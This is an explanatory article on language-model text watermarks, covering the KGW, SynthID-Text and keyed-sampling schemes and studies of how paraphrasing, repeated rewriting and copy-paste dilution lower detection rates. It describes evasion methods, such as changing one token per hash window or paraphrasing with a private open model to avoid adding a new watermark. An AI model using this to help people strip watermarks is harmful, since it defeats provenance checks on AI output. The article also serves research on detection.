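# Removing text watermarks by paraphrasing, translation and editing

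## How a text watermark is written, detected and weakened by edits

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a language model produces. The company running the model creates the pattern during generation by using a secret key to influence the choice between words that would work about equally well. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who has the key can count how often a text uses the words that the key makes more likely. A count far above chance is evidence that the model wrote the text.

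Some products now use such watermarks. Google watermarks the output of its Gemini chatbot, and *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude as well. The paper also cites the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to mark generated output in a machine-readable way.

People reword, shorten and translate text, or paste it into something longer, sometimes to hide where it came from but often for ordinary reasons. Each change removes some of the agreement between the text and the key. The amount removed depends on how the watermark ties words to the key. Whether a detector can still find the watermark also depends on how long the text is.

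### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 entries or more. Different models split the same text differently. Wang and Li show that "watermark" is one token for the model Qwen2.5, two for OPT ("water", "mark") and three for TinyLlama ("wat", "erm", "ark"). A detector that works on tokens therefore has to split the text exactly as the generating model did.

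To write the next token, the model computes a number called a logit for every entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i). The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Raschka (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "The weather today is cold and", where the candidates might be "grey" with probability 0.50, "overcast" with 0.30, "gloomy" with 0.15 and "cloudy" with 0.05. Any of the four would fit, and a watermark works by influencing which one is chosen. After "Barack" there is almost no choice, because "Obama" is nearly certain. This freedom of choice is called entropy, and low-entropy text such as computer code, set phrases or memorised passages carries little watermark, however long the key.

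### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that most research on removal uses as its reference point. Later papers call it KGW. At each position, the program hashes the previous h tokens, called the hash context, together with the secret key. The result seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list containing a fraction γ of all tokens and a red list containing the rest. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax, and draws the next token as usual. The lists change at the next position because the context has changed.

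Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, about 7.4 for δ = 2. If "overcast" and "cloudy" are both green after the weather sentence, their combined probability rises from 0.35 to about 0.80. But if "Obama" is red and has probability 0.99, it is still chosen about 93% of the time, even when every alternative is green. The bias therefore affects word choice mostly where several words would fit.

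Detection needs the key and the text, and neither the model nor the prompt. The detector recomputes the green list at each of the T positions and counts the green tokens. Unmarked text should contain about γT of them, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T), so the test statistic is

z = (green count − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T).

In the paper's opening example, with γ = 0.25, a 36-token passage would have 9 green tokens on average by chance. It had 28, which gives a z above 7. A common threshold is z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

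That last figure assumes that the colours of successive tokens are independent. Repetition breaks this assumption, because if "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the pair recurs. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) found that the plain test flagged slightly more human text than the formula predicts. Counting each repeated token sequence only once removed most of the excess.

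The scheme works well on unedited output. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the first paper's detector caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts at a threshold of z = 4. It missed mainly low-entropy passages, including some news text that the model had reproduced almost word for word.

An edit weakens this watermark in two ways. If the editor lacks the key, the replacement token is green only with probability γ. The replacement is also part of the hash context for the next h tokens, so the detector computes the wrong lists for them and they, too, count as green only by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this attack amplification. With h = 5 and γ = 0.5, changing one token produces an average of 2.5 extra red tokens after it. Insertions and deletions disturb the same short stretch, after which the contexts match again. A small h therefore limits the damage, but it also makes it easier for an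 outsider to work out the lists from the model's output. The first paper suggests h = 2 or 3 as a compromise when the lists are to stay secret.

### Other ways of tying words to the key

Unigram is KGW with the hash context removed. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, use one fixed green list for all positions, so changing a token affects only that token's colour. They prove that η insertions, deletions or replacements in a text of n tokens lower z by at most (1+γ/2)η/√n, provided that η is a modest share of n. For 40 edits in 400 tokens and γ = 0.5, z falls by at most 2.5, wherever the edits are made. Zhao and colleagues describe the scheme as twice as robust as KGW by this measure. However, a fixed list is easier for an attacker to learn, and a human text that happens to repeat a few green words can score high by accident.

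SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, keeps the model's probabilities unchanged but changes how the program draws tokens from them. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens produce a seed, which defines several scoring functions that each give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the program draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, which may include duplicates. After the weather sentence, these might be "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "cloudy" once each. The program pairs the candidates at random, and the token in each pair with the higher score under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second function is used to score the next round and the third to score the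 final. The paper's experiments generally use 30 rounds.

Averaged over seeds, each token still appears with the probability the model assigned it. But the winning tokens tend to have high scores, so the SynthID-Text detector averages the scores over all positions and scoring functions. For unmarked text, this mean is near one half. Raschka, working from Anthropic's published material, describes the same process for Claude, in which the key and recent context determine a seed, the seed determines the scores, and the scores bias the choice of token. Because each seed depends on a four-token context, replacing one word can spoil the evidence at up to five positions, the same as for KGW with h = 4.

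Another family of watermarks, keyed sampling, uses the key to generate the random numbers that determine which token is picked. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, proposed the best-known version. Each candidate token i receives a keyed random number ξ_i between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(ξ_i)/p_i, where p_i is the token's probability. If "grey" received 0.30, "overcast" 0.80, "gloomy" 0.95 and "cloudy" 0.60, the program would pick "gloomy" despite its probability of 0.15. Over many draws, each token is picked as often as its probability dictates, but the picked tokens have unusually large ξ values, which a detector with the key can identify. In Aaronson's version, the numbers come from a hash of the preceding tokens, so edits weaken the watermark in the same way as in KGW.

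Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, take the numbers from a long secret sequence instead, one element per position. Replacing a token then affects the watermark only at that position. Inserting or deleting a token shifts everything after it against the sequence, so the detector searches for the best alignment between blocks of text and stretches of the key, using a form of edit distance that tolerates gaps. *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (2025), a comparison of watermarks on medical text, lists the scheme as EXP-edit. In output from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the watermark from 35 tokens after random edits to 40–50% of them. The results were much weaker for Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model whose answers have less entropy. The search is also slow, and its running time grows with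 the length of the key sequence.

### Measuring detection, and checking the meaning

A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer unmarked texts but misses more watermarked ones. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked texts that the detector flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that it flags. A TPR is uninformative on its own, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 1. Researchers therefore fix the FPR, often at 1%, set the threshold to match and report the TPR at that threshold. The reported TPR can depend heavily on the FPR chosen. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase KGW text, the TPR was 0.565 at 1% FPR and 0.853 at 10%, for the same texts with the same scores.

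Many papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random watermarked text scores above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But the AUC covers all false positive rates, most of which hardly anyone would accept in practice. A detector could miss every watermarked text at FPRs below 1%, catch all of them above that, and still have an AUC of 0.99, because the range below 1% is only one hundredth of the horizontal axis.

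In the first KGW paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had another language model replace a tenth of the words in 200-token texts. The AUC fell by only 0.01, but the TPR fell from 0.984 to 0.819 at z = 4 and from 0.977 to 0.577 at z = 5. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student needs a strict threshold such as z = 5, so an AUC near 1 gives little assurance that the detector will catch edited text.

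An attack that removes the watermark but ruins the text proves little, so experiments also test whether the meaning survived. Two common automatic scores are P-SP and BERTScore. P-SP uses a model trained on paraphrases to turn each text into a vector, then measures how similar the directions of the two vectors are. Its developers treat 0.7 as the level of an expert paraphrase. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in their later study that a human continuation and an unwatermarked machine continuation of the same prompt score just under 0.5. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each token in its context, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. Raw BERTScores tend to fall near the top of the scale, so a score of 0.9 indicates less similarity than it seems to. Either score can miss a wrong date or a dropped "not", and P-SP was not designed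 for computer code. Neither score measures the quality of the prose. For fluency, papers usually report perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for a language model to predict.

### How much evidence survives an edit

Suppose an attacker without the key replaces each token independently with probability p. A position keeps its evidence only if its own token is intact and so are all h tokens in its hash context. That is h + 1 tokens, each of which survives with probability 1 − p, so the position keeps its evidence with probability

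s = (1 − p)^(h+1).

With a fifth of the tokens replaced, s is 0.64 for h = 1 and 0.33 for h = 4. Unigram uses no context, so it behaves as if h = 0. The position-keyed scheme does too, as long as the attacker only substitutes tokens.

| Share of tokens replaced | h = 0 (Unigram, position-keyed) | h = 1 (KGW as first tested) | h = 4 (SynthID-Text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
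| 30% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The formula agrees fairly well with a rougher estimate by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. They start with 1,000 green tokens, with γ = 0.5 and h = 1, and expect 200 red tokens after an attacker who lacks the key changes 200. The survival formula gives 180 because it does not count a position twice when both its own token and the one before it have changed. The z-score is about 19 by their estimate and 20 by the formula, far above the usual detection thresholds.

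The table assumes that edits hit each token independently. Real edits don't, so they can destroy less or more of the evidence than it predicts. If someone rewrites one solid block of 200 tokens in a text of 1,000, with h = 4, the damage covers about 204 positions and nearly 80% of the evidence survives. If the same person replaces every fifth token, each token and the four before it include exactly one changed token, and no evidence survives. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that an attacker can break a hashed watermark by changing one token per window. A human reviser who reworks some sentences and leaves others alone will usually do less damage than the table suggests.

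The effect of edits also depends on how the hash combines the context tokens. The formula applies to a hash that changes whenever any context token does. The later study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried a "minimum" rule, in which only the token with the smallest keyed value sets the seed. Under this rule, if two of four context tokens disappear, the seed still has an even chance of being right. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text, the watermark weakened as h grew with the ordinary hash but remained strong at wider contexts with the minimum rule. However, the minimum rule made the text less varied.

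### How much more text makes up for the loss

Damaged positions do not count against the watermark. They revert to chance, which means that they are green with probability γ. If the green share was g before the attack, it is therefore about γ + s(g − γ) afterwards. Write the share after the attack as γ(1 + ε), so that ε is the relative excess over chance. Putting γ(1 + ε)T into the formula for z as the green count gives

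z = ε√(γT/(1−γ)), and hence T = z²(1−γ)/(γε²).

Halving the excess of green tokens over chance quadruples the text needed to detect a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues state this rule in their later study, and much of their case for watermarking rests on it. If the green share expected by chance is γ = 0.25 and the detection threshold is z = 4, detection needs T = 48/ε² tokens, where ε is the excess as a fraction of γ. A green share of 0.55 is 120% above chance and needs about 33 tokens. A share of 0.35 is 40% above chance and needs 300, and a share of 0.30 is 20% above chance and needs 1,200.

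These are the lengths at which the average score reaches the threshold, so roughly half of the texts would still score below it. Under the usual normal approximation, a detector would need about 630 tokens instead of 300 to detect 95% of texts at a green share of 0.35.

Replacing tokens multiplies ε by s, and so multiplies the required length by 1/s². In the text with a green share of 0.55, replacing a fifth of the tokens at random raises the required length from 33 tokens to about 81 for h = 1, which is still a short paragraph, and to about 310 for h = 4. An attack that looks very effective on a 100-token answer may therefore fail on an essay, so a detection rate means little without the length of the text.

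A longer text is easier to detect only if it still has an excess of green tokens. If ε = 0, the green share equals γ and the expected z is zero at every length, so a book is no easier to detect than a tweet. Someone can bring ε to zero by rewriting the text so thoroughly that no token keeps its old context, or by using the key to balance the colours. Kirchenbauer and colleagues expect ordinary paraphrase to leave some excess, because people and programs reuse names, long words and stock phrases from the original, and each reused sequence longer than the hash context keeps its colours.

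## Paraphrasing by language models and by people: the Maryland study

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, ran the best-known test of whether real paraphrases leave some of the watermark behind. They had two language models and a group of graduate students rewrite watermarked text, then measured how detection improved as the detector was given more of the rewritten text. They concluded that the watermark survives paraphrase if there is enough text. Two other groups tested the same watermark that year and stressed how easily paraphrase defeats it. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the length of the texts and the strictness of the detection threshold.

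### Rewriting by GPT-3.5 and DIPPER

For the machine experiments, the Maryland researchers had LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, continue passages of web text. They watermarked the output with KGW, using γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and a hash context of one token. Two other models then rewrote each text in full. These were GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at the time, and DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser introduced in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023). The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the text has a watermark but doesn't know the key, γ or the width of the hash context.

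Before the attack, the AUC was above 0.999. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens and by less than 0.1 for originals of 600 tokens. The researchers also ran the detector on longer and longer opening stretches of the rewritten texts. The AUC rose steadily and was above 0.9 by 600 tokens for both paraphrasers. The study also tried pasting watermarked passages into human writing. When only a quarter of the final text was watermarked, this weakened detection more than either paraphraser did.

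GPT-3.5 tended to summarise, which complicates these results. It cut originals of both 600 and 1,000 tokens to about 300 on average, while DIPPER's versions averaged about 500 and 800 tokens respectively. Asking GPT-3.5 to keep the original length didn't solve the problem.

Some of the drop in detection under GPT-3.5 is therefore due to missing text rather than rewording. Halving a text lowers its expected z by about 30% even if the share of green tokens stays the same. The shortening also affects the recovery at 600 tokens, because few of GPT-3.5's rewrites were that long, and those may well be the ones it changed least. If so, the AUC at that length overstates how well the watermark survives paraphrasing. DIPPER shortened its texts much less, so its curve is better evidence that detection recovers.

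Longer originals also didn't give the detector more text to analyze, because GPT-3.5 still returned about 300 tokens. A detector would have to combine several documents from the same source to get 600 tokens of paraphrased text.

The researchers repeated the test on other kinds of text and with two more models. Computer code, which has low entropy, had the weakest watermark before paraphrasing, and its watermark was also among the hardest to detect afterward. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 weakened the watermark more than paraphrasing with DIPPER in about eight of twelve combinations of model and text type.

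### Fourteen graduate students

The human study used different text and a stronger watermark. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA for answering questions, wrote answers to questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Its output has less entropy than LLaMA's, so the researchers raised δ from 2 to 4. They selected 60 answers from the 2,758 questions, all longer than 200 tokens and with a z above 9. They wanted texts with a clear watermark to remove, but this meant the students started with answers more heavily marked than usual.

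Fourteen computer science students, including native and non-native English speakers, rewrote the answers in one 90-minute session. They knew about the watermark, and their task was to reword each answer until a detector could no longer find it, while keeping the meaning and length. They could spend up to ten minutes on each answer and use a dictionary or thesaurus, but no AI writing tools. Everyone got a free dinner, and the three students with the lowest detection scores each won a $100 gift card. The rewrites kept the meaning well, with P-SP scores far above 0.7, the level of an expert paraphrase.

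The students removed more of the watermark than either model did, but their text still crossed the detection threshold after about 800 tokens on average (roughly 500 words). The paper's abstract gives the false positive rate as 1 in 100,000, while its appendix uses z = 4, which corresponds to about 3 in 100,000. Results differed a lot between students. Two hardly affected the watermark, and their text crossed the threshold after about 250 tokens. Another paraphrased well but handed in too little text for a conclusive test.

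The 800 tokens are a total over several answers by the same student. A rough calculation with the formula for z shows that a single answer is harder to detect. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a z threshold of about 4.3. To reach that in 800 tokens with γ = 0.25, a text needs a green share of about 0.32, compared with 0.25 by chance. A single answer of 250 tokens with the same green share has an expected z of only 2.4. A detector with the 4.3 threshold would usually miss it, and one with a false positive rate of 1%, where the threshold is about 2.3, would catch it about half the time.

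An original answer of 250 tokens with z = 9, the lowest score that the researchers accepted, had a green share of about 0.50, which is 0.25 above chance. The students reduced this excess to about 0.07, roughly a quarter of its original size. With a hash context of one token, an attacker who replaced words at random would have to replace about half of them to reduce the excess as much.

Thirteen or fourteen people are a small sample, and they were working fast for a modest prize. Someone with more at stake could spend an hour on a page. But most people who edit a chatbot's answer aren't trying to remove a watermark, and they will usually change less than these students did.

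### What a paraphrase leaves behind

Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute the surviving evidence to word sequences reused from the original. With a hash context of one token, reusing two neighbouring tokens is enough to preserve the colour of the second. Suppose the original is "Plants use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into sugar" and the paraphrase is "With the help of sunlight, plants convert carbon dioxide into sugar". If each word is one token, "dioxide", "into" and "sugar" still follow the same words as before, so they keep their colours. The colours of the other words depend on chance because the words before them have changed.

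Some of these leftovers give the detector little evidence. "Dioxide" after "carbon" is about as predictable as "Obama" after "Barack", so it carries hardly any watermark. The same is true of the later pieces of a long word or a name. "Sugar" is better evidence, because the model could have written "food" or "glucose" instead. A paraphraser tends to keep technical terms and names because they have no good substitute, and the watermark was often already weakest there. This may partly explain why so little of the students' original excess survived.

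The researchers also told GPT-3.5 not to reuse pairs of neighbouring words from the original, but this worked less well than their other instructions. GPT-3.5 was weak by today's standards, and a better model might follow such an instruction more closely.

### DIPPER and the results in its own paper

Only three of the 25 earlier paraphrasing papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed described a model that could handle more than one sentence. DIPPER can merge sentences, split them and move material between them, which a program that rewrites sentences one by one can't do.

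DIPPER's training data came from foreign novels with more than one English translation, because two translations of the same paragraph are paraphrases of each other. The researchers matched the sentences of the two versions by meaning, took a short run of them and shuffled the sentences in one version. They then calculated one number for how much the two versions differed in vocabulary and another for how much they differed in word order. The model was given the shuffled sentences, the two numbers and the surrounding text, and learned to produce the other translator's version. Once it had been trained on 6.3 million such pairs, a user could set the two numbers to choose how heavily it rewrote a text. Because it uses the surrounding text, it can also make changes such as replacing "he" with "Churchill".

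To test DIPPER on watermarked text, Krishna and colleagues used KGW with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 on GPT2-XL and OPT-13B. The models wrote 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages and answers to questions from Reddit. DIPPER then paraphrased each text once. The table gives the share of texts that the detector caught at an FPR of 1%.

| Amount of rewriting | GPT2-XL, Wikipedia | OPT-13B, Wikipedia | GPT2-XL, questions | OPT-13B, questions |
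|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| About 20% of vocabulary | 97.1% | 96.2% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| About 40% of vocabulary | 85.8% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 87.3% |
| About 60% of vocabulary | 68.9% | 63.7% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| About 60%, with reordering | 57.2% | 52.8% | 55.8% | 51.4% |

The watermark withstood paraphrasing better than the other detectors in the study, as Krishna and colleagues note. DetectGPT, which uses statistical signs to detect machine writing without a watermark, fell from 70.3% to 4.6% on the same GPT2-XL continuations.

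The heavier rewrites didn't always keep the meaning, although they scored well on the automatic measure. At the 60% vocabulary setting without reordering, about 97% of the Wikipedia paraphrases had a higher P-SP score than a typical human paraphrase. The researchers also hired three English teachers and editors to judge 60 paraphrases. These readers rated 95% of the lightest paraphrases as nearly or approximately equivalent to the original, but only 70% of those at the 60% setting. Most of the rest kept some of the information but differed in significant ways. DIPPER sometimes dropped content or changed unfamiliar names. The readers didn't see any paraphrases with reordering, which did the most damage to the watermark. Some of the texts that escaped the detector had therefore probably lost part of their meaning.

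Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't depend on exact wording. The company stores everything its model writes and, when someone submits a text, searches the store for a close match. In one test, this caught 97.8% of the heaviest paraphrases of GPT2-XL's answers to questions, compared with 55.8% for the watermark. That store held only 3,000 texts, but in a larger test with 15 million texts the search still caught between 80% and 97% of paraphrases, depending on the type of text. The company has to keep its users' output and let outsiders query it, which is a drawback even if they only get a yes or no. The Maryland group confirmed that such a search detects paraphrased text at least as well as a watermark does, but the watermark did better when someone had pasted a short passage into a longer human text.

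### How far the 2023 results disagree

A detector can have a detection rate of only 57% and still have an AUC above 0.9. If the z-scores of human and paraphrased texts follow normal curves of equal width, a TPR of 57.2% at 1% FPR means that the average paraphrased text has a z of about 2.5, and the AUC is 0.96. If the texts were 200 tokens long instead of 300, the AUC would be about 0.93, which is within the range that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found at that length. Scores for paraphrased text probably vary more than this, because some rewrites are more thorough than others, and the AUC would then be somewhat lower.

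Under the same assumption, the Maryland study's AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a TPR of only about 30% at 1% FPR. Even if the scores of paraphrased texts spread twice as widely as those of human texts, the TPR would be about 60%. Detection that recovers to an AUC of 0.9 is therefore still much weaker than the near-certain detection of unedited text.

Krishna and colleagues didn't test longer text. If every paraphrase keeps the same excess of green tokens, detecting 95% of the heaviest GPT2-XL paraphrases at 1% FPR would take about 750 tokens. That is close to the Maryland group's figure for students, but at a much looser threshold. The two studies also used different values of γ and different amounts of rewriting, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Still, the DIPPER results are consistent with the claim that more text restores detection.

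The estimate of 750 tokens holds only if every paraphrase keeps some of the watermark. If one writer in ten removes all of it, the detection rate can't rise above about 90%, however long the text is. The average scores that Kirchenbauer and colleagues report for human writers can't rule this out.

### Paraphrasing more than once

An attacker can also paraphrase the paraphrase. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested this on watermarked passages of about 300 tokens. In the paper's January 2025 revision, the detector caught 99.8% of the unedited passages at 1% FPR. One round of paraphrasing lowered this to 80.7% with DIPPER and to 54.6% with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a general-purpose chat model. The latter figure is close to the 56.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured when ChatGPT paraphrased KGW text. Two rounds brought the detection rate below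 50%, and five brought it below 20%.

Each round of paraphrasing can change sequences that survived the last one. In principle, a longer text can still make up for the loss, but the length needed rises quickly. A TPR of 20% at 1% FPR corresponds to an average z of about 1.5 in 300 tokens. Raising that to 4 would take more than 2,000 tokens of text that had been paraphrased five times. Sadasivan and colleagues found detection close to chance at 50 to 100 tokens, and they accept that it may be more reliable on longer texts.

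The effect on text quality is less clear. Krishna and colleagues decided against running DIPPER on its own output because they expected the meaning to drift too far from the original. Sadasivan and colleagues, who collected quality ratings for each round, report that repeated paraphrasing degrades the text only slightly in many cases. But small errors add up, so an attacker who cares about accuracy would have to check the final version against the original.

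Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that there is a theoretical limit to detection. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between machine text and human text. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. They prove that no detector can have an AUC above

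1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV = 0.1, for example, the limit is just under 0.60. A watermark increases the distance, but a perfect paraphraser would remove the increase. It would choose at random among all texts with the same meaning, so its wording would not depend on the key.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues reply that nobody had built a paraphraser like that. GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than LLaMA-7B, yet it still left traces of LLaMA-7B's watermark. They also cite a proof by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues that any difference between two sources becomes detectable with enough samples. The two theorems can both be true, because the distance between sources grows with the length of the text as long as each stretch contains some trace of the key. Detection therefore depends on whether real paraphrasers leave a small trace or none, and only experiments can show which.

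### Tests with newer paraphrasers

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, August 2026) tested paraphrasing on a new kind of watermark for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The watermark is meant for stolen models. A thief can switch off a watermark that the company adds during generation, so the researchers trained this one into the model's weights. They secretly chose three experts and trained them to make tokens on a fixed green list more likely. To check a text, the owner runs it through the watermarked model, finds the positions where those experts were active and tests whether green tokens follow unusually often.

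The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, paraphrase each text once. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for text from OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for text from a DeepSeek model. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts, so paraphrasing didn't produce extra false alarms. The paraphrases seem to have kept the meaning reasonably well. On a version of BERTScore that gives unrelated texts a score of 0 and identical ones a score of 1, they scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

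These figures don't show that paraphrasers have become better at removing KGW, because this watermark is easier to damage than KGW. A paraphrase changes which experts are active as well as which tokens appear. The detector also gets less evidence from each text, because the secret experts are active at only a little over a third of positions, so a 300-token text has roughly 110 tokens that count. Even without an attack, the detector catches only about half of 100-token texts.

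Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest combining several texts from the same source to get more evidence, but they don't report how detection after paraphrasing varies with length. The Maryland group's main claim, that longer texts can compensate for paraphrasing, therefore remains untested for this watermark. If the watermark's score grows with length as z does for KGW, catching 95% of paraphrased texts would take about four times as much text for OLMoE and two and a half times as much for DeepSeek.

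KGW also needs to be retested with a paraphraser from 2026. Today's best models follow instructions about length far better than GPT-3.5 did, so they would probably leave the detector more text. But they may also reword that text more completely and keep fewer of the original sequences. The experiments from 2023 don't show which of these opposing effects is larger. None of the paraphrasers described here was trained against a particular watermark, but some researchers have since built ones that are.

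The evidence on human paraphrasing is even older. Nobody appears to have repeated the student experiment since 2023 with more people, more time, or ordinary chatbot answers instead of heavily watermarked ones. Anyone running a new study would also have to decide what counts as human rewriting, since many people now revise their text with AI.

A language model used for paraphrasing can add a watermark of its own. Krishna and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the paraphraser must be a different model from the one that wrote the text, or its output will contain the same pattern. They also warned that any commercial chatbot's output might be watermarked, whichever company ran it, so they expected serious attackers to use a private model. Now that both Gemini and Claude have watermarks, someone who asks Claude to reword an answer from Gemini may weaken Google's pattern but will probably add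 Anthropic's. Google's detector might then miss the text while Anthropic's finds it. People can avoid this by running an open model on their own computer, and a 7-billion-parameter model like the one in the 2026 test is small enough for that.

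## Watermarked passages mixed into human writing

If someone pastes two paragraphs from a chatbot into an essay without editing them, only the first h tokens of each pasted passage stop providing evidence of the watermark, because their hash context now includes the writer's own words. But the standard test counts green tokens over the whole document, so the human writing brings the proportion of green tokens closer to what would be expected by chance. Researchers call this dilution, or a copy-paste attack when it is deliberate.

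### How dilution lowers the score

Suppose that a share q of a document's tokens is watermarked and that these tokens have a green share of g. The green share of the whole document is then γ + q(g − γ). The relative excess over chance falls from ε to qε, so the document length needed for a given z grows by 1/q²:

T = z²(1−γ)/(γq²ε²).

With γ = 0.25, a threshold of z = 4 and a green share of 0.55 in watermarked text, a fully watermarked document needs about 33 tokens for its average score to reach the threshold. If a quarter of the tokens are watermarked (q = 0.25), the document's green share falls to 0.325 and it needs about 530 tokens, of which 133 are watermarked. At q = 0.1, the green share is 0.28 and the document needs about 3,300 tokens, of which 330 are watermarked. Adding human text therefore increases the amount of machine text that can escape detection.

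For a passage of fixed length, z is inversely proportional to the square root of the document's length. A 150-token passage with a green share of 0.55 has an expected z of 8.5 by itself, 4.2 in a document of 600 tokens and 1.0 in one of 10,000. Unlike paraphrasing, adding human text doesn't destroy the evidence, so a detector that tested only the passage's 150 tokens would still get 8.5.

### The Maryland copy-paste experiment

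In their 2023 study of paraphrasing, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also inserted watermarked passages from LLaMA-7B into human writing on the same subject. They labeled each test with the number of passages and the share of the final text that is watermarked. CP-3-10%, for example, means three passages that together make up 10% of the document. In a document of 1,000 tokens, each passage would have about 33 tokens.

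The paper gives two incompatible results for documents in which 25% of the tokens are watermarked. Its introduction reports an AUC above 0.95 for 150 watermarked tokens in a 600-token document, but its results section reports an AUC below 0.85 for the same share and length. For 200-token documents with that share, the results section reports an AUC below 0.7.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. A different detector is an unlikely cause, because the study's alternative detector, WinMax, performed about as well as the ordinary z-test at a 25% share. The choice of hash shouldn't matter much either, since pasting leaves nearly all the contexts intact.

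The lower figures most likely belong to the tests with a 10% share. If watermarked and human scores follow normal curves of equal width, a green share of 0.55 gives an AUC at 600 tokens of about 0.999 when 25% of the text is watermarked and 0.88 when 10% is. At 200 tokens, the values are 0.96 and 0.76. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.999 on undiluted 200-token texts, and even a watermark just strong enough to produce that result would give about 0.91 at a 25% share and 600 tokens. If the lower figures do come from the 10% tests, the paper's finding that dilution to 25% hurts detection more than paraphrasing does applies instead to dilution to 10%.

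### Searching for the passage with WinMax

WinMax, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed for diluted text, calculates a z-score for every continuous span of tokens and keeps the highest. It needs no change to the watermark. Running totals of the green tokens make each span quick to score, but a 1,000-token document has about half a million spans.

With so many spans, some will score highly by chance. Six green tokens in a row have a z-score of 4.2 when γ = 0.25, and about one in six unmarked documents of 1,000 tokens will contain such a run. A threshold of z = 4 would therefore produce frequent false alarms. The researchers instead ran WinMax on human text and used the resulting scores to set the threshold.

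This stricter threshold is a disadvantage when the watermark is spread throughout the text. The scores of human and watermarked texts also overlap more on short documents. WinMax clearly beat the ordinary test only when 10% or less of the document was watermarked. In the CP-3-10% test at 1,000 tokens, a green share of 0.55 in the watermarked passages would give an expected z of about 2.2 for the whole document but 4.0 for each passage.

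The study also compared watermarking with two other kinds of detection. Searching a store of the model's past output did worse than the watermark on diluted text. The search compares the submitted document with complete stored outputs, so a document that shares only a short passage with one of them doesn't score as very similar. The search did worse even though the surrounding text in its test was another answer from the same model to the same prompt, which probably made a match easier. DetectGPT, which earlier work had found better than trained classifiers, was unreliable under every attack. Only watermark detection kept improving steadily as diluted documents grew longer.

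### Finding short passages in long documents

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WaterSeeker*, tested a much more diluted case. They inserted one watermarked passage of 100 to 400 tokens into a Wikipedia text of 10,000 tokens, using either KGW or Aaronson's keyed sampling scheme. Each test had 300 documents with a watermarked passage and 300 without. They set the threshold so that a given span of unmarked text would exceed it about one time in a million.

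The program WaterSeeker first averages the token scores over a sliding window of 50 tokens. It marks regions as suspicious where this average is more than halfway from the document's mean to the mean of its highest scores, and joins regions that are close together. It then runs the full test only on spans that start and end near the edges of each region, so it doesn't have to test all of the roughly 50 million spans in the document. The table gives results for passages from Llama-2-7B.

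| Method | Passages missed, KGW | Passages missed, Aaronson's scheme | Unmarked documents flagged, KGW | Seconds per document, KGW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-document test | 98.3% | 98.0% | 0% | not given |
| Fixed window of 200 tokens | 30.0% | 38.0% | 0.3% | 1.76 |
| WinMax | 19.3% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 1,632 |
| WaterSeeker | 21.3% | 30.0% | 1.7% | 1.75 |

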